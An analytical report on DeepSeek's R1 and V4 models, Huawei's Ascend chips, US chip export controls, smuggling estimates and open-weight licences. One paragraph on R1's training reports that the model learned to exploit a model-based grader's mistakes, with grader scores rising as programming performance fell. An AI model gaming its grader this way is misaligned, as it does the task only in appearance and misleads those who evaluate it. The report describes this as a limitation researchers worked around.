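OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could solve much harder problems if it learned to reason at length before answering, but it kept the training method secret. DeepSeek found a method that worked and published it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025.

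DeepSeek began with V3's pre-trained weights and gave the model mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that a program could check. It did not show the model any worked examples. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the right places. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gave each answer a score relative to the others in its group:

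A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is that answer's reward. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less so, with limits on how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO does without one, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

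Reinforcement learning on V3 produced R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, though nobody had trained it to do this. But V3's pre-training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as many answers from the web written by OpenAI's models, which bears on later accusations of distillation. So reinforcement learning probably strengthened abilities that V3 already partly had.

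R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started from V3 again and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then used more reinforcement learning and a broader set of examples that included writing. In a final stage, it also rewarded helpfulness and safety, as judged by other models. These stages improved usability much more than reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, and its score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, its score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

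DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the method works less well when a program can't check the answer. For tasks such as writing, another model has to do the grading, and the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In one experiment, the grader's scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The researchers therefore used such graders only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

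### Why Nvidia's shares fell

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then.

Nvidia's share price depended on investors expecting its customers to need more and more chips. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, and many reports put its cost at $6 million, although that figure was for V3's final training run. If a small Chinese company could do that with weakened chips, American companies might have ordered far more than they needed. V3's cost had been public for a month, so investors were probably reacting more to R1's performance and sudden popularity than to new information about cost.

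People drew several conclusions from the episode, and some have held up better than others. The idea that anyone could now build a leading model for $6 million was wrong from the start, for the reasons listed above. DeepSeek's own fundraising is enough to show that it takes more money.

The prediction that demand for chips would fall was also wrong. The big American technology companies kept raising their capital spending, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than before its share price fell. Greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for a given result, but it also makes each chip more useful. A company with 100,000 chips can use DeepSeek's published methods too, and cheaper models attract more users.

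V3 is weak evidence for some commentators' conclusion that export controls had failed, because the first version of the controls allowed the H800. V3 shows what a very good team could do with slower links between good chips.

The view that American developers had only a short lead has held up best, because the lags measured after R1 have mostly stayed at several months. DeepSeek also showed that a rival could work out a secret training method fairly quickly. It then published its own method, so other developers no longer had to work one out themselves.

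### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is three times V3's compute but about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, while CAISI, using broader tests, estimated that it was about eight months behind.

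V4 gains the most efficiency on very long texts. Some of its layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries and then read only the most relevant entries. Other layers merge much longer stretches of tokens and read all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 did, and 10% as much cache.

In September DeepSeek followed V4 with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights. According to DeepSeek (2026), it uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, and its cache takes up a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation's. This suits software agents, which read far more than they write and often reread the same files at every step.

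The prices reflect this. Outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million new input tokens, $0.003 per million cached input tokens, and $0.60 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Peak prices are double. At off-peak prices, a step in which an agent reads 100,000 tokens, 95,000 of them cached, and writes 1,000 costs about $0.0016. Without the cache discount, it would cost almost ten times as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger but costs about 13 times as much for new input and 17 times as much for output.

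DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Pro. Since 14 September it has sent V4-Pro requests to the newer model, and it will do so until V4.1-Pro is ready. This saves a lot of compute because V4.1-Flash uses at most a third as many weights per token as V4-Pro. But 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that V4.1-Flash still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond.

### Running models on Huawei's chips

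Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Software for new models usually appears first for Nvidia hardware, and owners of other chips may wait months. V4 was the first model that several Chinese chips could run from launch day, according to TrendForce (2026). DeepSeek had worked with Huawei before the release, and it tested its method for moving tokens between experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. But at the time it published only the Nvidia version of the code.

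According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. This does not mean that DeepSeek trained V4 on them, although some readers took it that way. Huawei's presentation covered inference, and leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, according to the South China Morning Post.

During the autumn, DeepSeek's support for Ascend became extensive enough for the research firm SemiAnalysis to examine it in detail, along with an Ascend version of TileLang, the language DeepSeek uses to program chips. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, with support for the Ascend 950. DeepSeek says that Ascend chips already handle large numbers of V4.1-Flash users and that each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *Domestic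 computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Outsiders can now inspect and run the code, but the hourly figure comes from DeepSeek alone and is revenue rather than profit.

DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain under a presumption of denial for export to China. Foreign companies also run DeepSeek's models, so this support does not prove that DeepSeek has Blackwell chips.

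### Training models on Huawei's chips

Training is harder than inference on any chip, and a new chip makes the difference larger:

- **Memory.** V4-Pro's weights take up roughly a terabyte when the model is running, because most of them are 4-bit numbers. Training with a common method needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, the corrections and the running averages behind them. For 1.6 trillion weights, that is about 26 terabytes, before any intermediate results.
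- **Coordination.** An operator can serve users from many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others carry on. In a training run, all the chips have to exchange corrections at every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands.
- **Software.** Engineers need fast, correct code for working out the corrections to the weights as well as for producing the output. Nvidia's customers have had well over a decade to write and debug such code.
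- **Precision.** A small arithmetic error during inference may spoil one answer. In training, errors can build up over many thousands of steps and ruin the weights.

In June 2026 a team that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) attributes the number of chips to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. DeepSeek was not among the partners that the post named.

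The institute's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives much stronger evidence because it includes detailed measurements. With the publicly available set-up, the chips achieved only 11.67% of their theoretical speed on V4-Pro, because communication took up 52% of the working time and V4's attention took about a quarter of the rest. Ascend chips are good at large, regular multiplications, but V4's attention has to collect scattered pieces of data, and the arithmetic units were mostly idle meanwhile. After the team rearranged the work and rewrote the slowest code, the figure rose to 34.22%, about what DeepSeek achieved with V3 on H800s by the rough calculation above.

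So engineers can train a very large model on Ascend chips reasonably efficiently. But the institute was adapting a finished model to problems such as scheduling and transport planning, and its main dataset had only 10,000 examples. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. For V3, pre-training took more than 500 times as many chip-hours as post-training. Hardware faults and small errors have many more chances to do damage in a longer run on more chips.

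DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips. The claim comes from a Chinese newspaper, STAR Market Daily, which cited unnamed industry sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The reported target is to train on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Liang had already told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

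The timing is plausible. Huawei makes one version of the Ascend 950 mainly for inference and another, the 950DT, for training, which TrendForce expected by the end of 2026. DeepSeek's December figures came from 950DT machines, so it apparently has some of these chips already, although it was using them to serve customers. This doesn't confirm that DeepSeek will train V5 on them or that the training will work. DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 report, and a similar disclosure for V5 would show which chips it used.

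## Whether chip controls slow China's developers

Supporters of US export controls see DeepSeek's plan to train on Huawei chips as a sign that the controls hurt, while opponents see a sign that they backfire. The two sides had the same argument in January 2025, when R1 sent Nvidia's shares down. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for controls. He guessed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about four each year, and said that developers spend the savings on stronger models. By that standard DeepSeek was roughly on trend. Its model came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*.

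Amodei expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI. Otherwise the United States and its allies might have it alone for a while, and might use it to extend their lead. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, but one can test the argument anyway. It needs four premises:

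1. A model's capability depends heavily on compute.
2. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers have.
3. China cannot soon replace the missing chips with its own.
4. The delay is worth what the controls cost.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mainly disputes the last two. He thinks tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, and that American companies do more to hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. Nvidia would earn more if the controls were looser. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress.

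### What a shortage of compute costs

Training compute alone predicts capability poorly, since DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. But DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months later, when everyone's methods had improved. A shortage of compute mostly delays a developer, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay.

Multiply a developer's training compute by the efficiency of its methods, call the result its effective compute, and assume that capability depends on nothing else. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and a follower always has 1/K as much, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

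lag = ln K / ln g

years. Amodei's guess gives a factor of 4 for better methods. Training runs have also grown roughly fourfold a year, which makes g about 16. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would then be a little over eight months behind. Doubling the shortage adds three months, and only a sixteenfold shortage costs a full year.

By this formula, V3.2 should have taken about 20 months to catch up with Grok 4. Followers evidently get help that the formula doesn't include, such as published methods and the outputs of stronger models. xAI may also have used its chips badly, since GPT-5 did slightly better with far less compute. So the first premise holds, but more weakly than people usually assume, because even large differences in compute delay developers by only months.

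Developers with plenty of chips can also use the efficiency techniques that Chinese developers publish, so scarcity helps China catch up only if those techniques are worth more to companies with few or inferior chips. DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's slow chip-to-chip links is one such technique, but most of the company's others work on any hardware.

People who run Chinese AI companies mostly describe chips as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng told 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said that serving customers used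 up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Founders who have to explain a lag may prefer to blame chips, while Huawei has an interest in playing down the American curbs. One of its executives has claimed that domestic chipmakers have largely overcome them, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

### How much compute China has

Researchers usually count compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

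| Quantity | Estimate | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute that has gone to China since 2022 | About 10% of the world total (US: 72%) | | Customs records plus Chinese production |
| AI compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total | | Chip sales sorted by buyer, without smuggled chips |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known cases and dealer counts, scaled up |
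| Capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad, 2026 | About 1 million H100e | | Press report |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 10%, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at 5%. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. Epoch's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that China had lawfully bought or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million. Adding smuggled chips raises China's total to about 1.9 million, or between 8 and 9% of the world's.

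*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China a larger share, 15%, against 75% for the United States, but it counted only the large systems its researchers could find. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds because owners there disclose so little. On the customs estimate, all other countries, including France and Canada, share the remaining 18%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. If companies build most of what they have announced, it projects that Europe will have ten times as much by 2031, with 37% of it in France.

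The smuggling figure in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations. One starts from known cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100e. Half of these come from a single indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or failed cases, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), which gives about 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, though some of the same chips appear in both calculations. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch assumes is between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

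Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, though customs figures sometimes differ for innocent reasons. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be at least a million H100e, towards the upper end of Epoch's range.

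Renting became more popular after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives a figure of 1 million H100e for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule on remote access. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS had begun mapping these rentals in August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China and were vital to training K3. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

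The controls have reduced China's compute, but by less than one would expect from the rules. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States has roughly six times as much compute installed as Chinese companies can use, including the chips they rent. The controls explain only part of this gap. American companies also spend far more, so China would probably have been well behind even if Nvidia had been free to sell it any chip.

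### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell chip renting from smuggling. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Such renting was generally lawful at the time, but sending restricted chips on to China without a licence would have been a crime.

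US officials have established little in public. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a step that requires reasonable grounds for concern but no proof of a crime.

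The smuggling allegation rests largely on a gap between two chip counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch estimates that the missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, but its simulations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

Accounts also differ on why Commerce's inquiry stalled, though they could both be true. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the New York Times' version. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request that would be a normal way to protect a criminal case.

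In November, news organisations reported an affair between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang and a suspicion that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. The joint statement does not mention espionage. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and has stressed that its case against her is not about espionage. Alice Huang had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and returned as chief executive later in November. These events do not help establish where the 50,000 chips went.

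### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Without foreign chips, Chinese developers would depend on Huawei and smaller suppliers such as Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Domestic chips already make up over half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still leads in frontier training, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

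Half of the Chinese market is still a small amount of compute compared with Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Each Ascend is also weaker, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the edges of Epoch's confidence intervals.

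| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Trillion operations a second, 8-bit | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 5,000 |
| Trillion operations a second, 4-bit | 2,000 | not supported | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | | $40,000 |

Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more when running models for users.

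Huawei's chips are weaker partly because SMIC, the Shanghai company that makes most of them, cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC instead prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could use larger pieces of silicon to make up for this, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. For the Ascend 950, Huawei made the pieces smaller, going from two of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400.

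For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production even more. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. Half of this year's 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips use slower memory, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia is growing too, and with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would still make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times that much HBM, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11%.

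Huawei's best way to make up for weak chips is to connect more of them. Its newest system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but chips at opposite ends of Huawei's system share slower connections. Software is a further problem. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. However, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Cunningham examines.

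China does not need to match Nvidia's output to train a strong model. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. At the 34% efficiency that the Shenzhen team reached on Ascend chips, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. The run would leave no capacity for experiments or customers. The world's largest data centre, Colossus 2, has 14 times as much compute as the Huawei site. Domestic chips can probably keep China in the contest, but before the end of the decade they can't replace the compute it has been renting and smuggling.

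### The chips China turned down

Chinese companies bought permitted chips eagerly at first. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. After the US government allowed sales again that July, the Chinese government restricted imports. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in late July, but this is weak evidence about Chinese demand because the US ban covered most of the quarter.

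The H200, a much better chip, has not sold freely either. Nvidia made about 250,000 for China before reportedly switching that production capacity to newer chips for American customers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

China might have good reasons to refuse the H20 even if it is short of compute. The US government had banned the chip and then allowed it again within four months, and a developer that builds its software around a chip wants to know that it can buy more. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built. China's government also wants Huawei to have customers who will find the faults in its software. These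 benefits go to China's whole chip industry, while each developer has to use worse chips, so it makes sense that the government had to apply pressure.

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips also did fairly little harm to China's developers while they could rent Blackwells in Malaysia, because Blackwells are better than any chip Nvidia was allowed to ship to China. The November rule ends most of that access. If Beijing keeps out the H200 for another year, its pursuit of self-reliance will hold developers back much more than it did in 2025.

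These refusals weaken Huang's argument, since sales cannot keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing will not allow the purchases. But Chinese developers were willing to rent computing power, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer more easily than a seller can recover a chip. Rhodium examines a policy that would let Chinese customers rent American compute only through large American cloud companies.

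### Why the lag does not settle the argument

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Supporters of controls can point out that China has not caught up despite having world-class engineers, while opponents can point out that it has not fallen further behind after four years of controls.

Both sides can explain a steady lag. In the simple model above, a constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag, and a sixfold or sevenfold shortage would produce a lag of about eight months, close to the observed figure. But the lag would also be constant and about the right size if compute hardly mattered and a competent follower needed half a year to work out what the leader did and repeat it. The model's match with the observed lag is weak evidence because the growth rates in its formula are rough.

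Developers can fall months behind the frontier without facing export controls. Mistral can buy any chip it can afford, but its Medium 3 was nearly eight months behind. Amazon has more compute than all of China's developers combined, yet it released Ergo with a lag of 175 days. Lower revenue could be a simpler explanation for China's lag. The country's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

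The history since 2022 is also a poor test of strict controls, because China never faced them. Nvidia lawfully sold the H800 for about seven months and the H20 for more than a year, and smuggled and rented chips made up much of the remaining shortfall. The next year will be more informative. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would widen the compute gap from 6 to 12 times in 2027. If the formula is right about the importance of compute, the lag should then grow by about three months. If the lag doesn't grow, the opponents will have a much stronger case.

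In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to police distillation far more aggressively. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that the loss of distillation alone could widen the gap from 3–6 months to 9, about as much as the chip rule might. Because the two changes overlap, an increase in the average lag won't show which policy caused it.

Comparing Chinese companies with one another would help show whether chip controls slow them. Moonshot relied on rented chips, while DeepSeek has moved much of its work to Huawei chips. If both lose access to the outputs of American models but Moonshot falls further behind, the rental rule is the more likely cause, though the comparison would have to account for DeepSeek's new funding. Figures on how developers divide their chips between research, training and customers would be even more useful, because the controls could force a company to cancel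 experiments even if its next model arrives on time.

### What the controls cost

Lost sales in China have hurt Nvidia less than its lobbying suggests. In the quarter to late July 2025, its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, but its revenue from data-centre processors was $33.8 billion, only 1% less than in the previous quarter and 50% more than a year earlier. IFP argues that exporting the H200 while chips are scarce would leave the United States with less compute, because the same factory capacity could produce newer chips for American buyers. This argument depends on the shortage, because if Nvidia had spare factory capacity, each lost sale in China would be a real loss.

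How much the controls help Huawei is harder to estimate. They give it customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia, and each developer that adapts its code to Ascend chips makes it easier for the next. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 even when Washington allowed them. More orders also can't raise Huawei's output much while memory supply limits production. The help should matter more towards 2030, when CXMT can supply far more high-bandwidth memory.

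Allies bear part of the cost of the controls. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Netherlands gives up a lot of business for a policy designed largely in Washington. The November rule also puts data-centre companies in Singapore and Malaysia at a disadvantage to American ones. This may push some customers towards Chinese suppliers, though Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

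The most immediate drawback of the controls has been Chinese retaliation. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and Ford and Suzuki had to stop some production within weeks. That October it announced much wider limits, ten days after BIS had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so the threat did make Washington pause an export control.

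Whether a delay of several months is worth all this depends mainly on how frontier AI develops in the meantime. Rhodium says the main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If a model that can design its successor gives the first country to build it a lasting lead, a few months could matter a great deal, and Amodei's argument is strong. If such gains arrive gradually and spread quickly, China will have the same capabilities a little later, and the long-term drawbacks matter more.

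Rhodium's estimates for 2030 also show that the compute gap depends heavily on how fast China's own chipmakers expand production. Under strict controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China if Chinese production grows slowly, but only five times as much if it grows quickly. Under looser rules, it would have three to five times as much. By the formula above, ratios of 17, five and three correspond to lags of about a year, seven months and five months.

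## Open-weight release: what is published, why, and what follows

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which US chip controls do not prevent. People often call such models "open source", but developers differ considerably in what they release under that name and what they permit users to do with it.

### Four degrees of openness

| Degree | What the user gets | Examples | What the developer can still control |
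|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Answers through an app or programming interface | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max | Price, users, content and withdrawal |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with conditions on use | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open | Some commercial uses, by contract or lawsuit |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, free to use, change and sell | DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Almost nothing |
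| Full open source | The weights, training data and code | OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM | Almost nothing |

The usual permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Many developers now write their own licences with more conditions, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) surveys them. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, requires a separate agreement from companies that make more than $20 million a year, and Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for those above $10 billion. Some licences make users display the model's name, though Lambert thinks this rule has largely failed to stick. Others forbid certain uses. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 has an Apache licence. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

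The name of a licence can mislead. Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 under a "modified MIT" licence, but Willison (2025) points out in *Devstral 2* that the modification bars any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, according to the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, so a hospital in Lyon could download the file but would have no right to use it.

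Without the data and code that full open source requires, a user can't retrain the model from scratch, check whether test questions were in the training data, or search that data for harmful material. Nvidia's Nemotron models come close to full openness because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data. The standard definition of open source, which Mozilla lists in ten points, also forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of work. A revenue threshold would appear to break that rule even if the developer published everything.

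### Applying the terms to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI called Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model on 23 October 2026, but only promised to release the weights by 4 November. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that "open-weight" described an intention until then. Moonshot kept its promise, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the files are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. K3.1 Pro was therefore closed for 12 days, and Kimi K3 had been closed for 11 days in July. These delays give Moonshot a short period as the only seller of each model.

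Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a non-standard licence, "kimi-k3.1-pro", whose terms are probably similar to those of the K3 licence. The K3 licence requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling K3 as a hosted service, but lets companies use the model internally without paying. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Moonshot's licence for K2, a year earlier, only required very large users to display the model's name.

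Few people who can download the model can run it themselves (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 4-bit weights alone would fill 18 of them. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $540,000, not including the servers.

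Most users will therefore rent K3.1 Pro from a hosting company. To them it is much like a closed model with several competing sellers. They benefit from the competition, but they still send their data to the hosting company and depend on it to keep the service running.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that sells access to a closed model can raise the price, change or withdraw the model, or ban a user. Since September, DeepSeek has answered requests for V4-Pro with the newer V4.1-Flash, but a company that downloaded V4-Pro's weights can keep running the original for as long as it has the hardware. This matters to a bank or hospital that has spent months testing one version. The company would also be safe from an order like the one that temporarily cut off foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June.

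The developer can publish its next model on stricter terms or not at all, but copies of the old one stay in use (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The developer cannot repair a flaw in those copies, see what people do with them or stop a criminal from using them.

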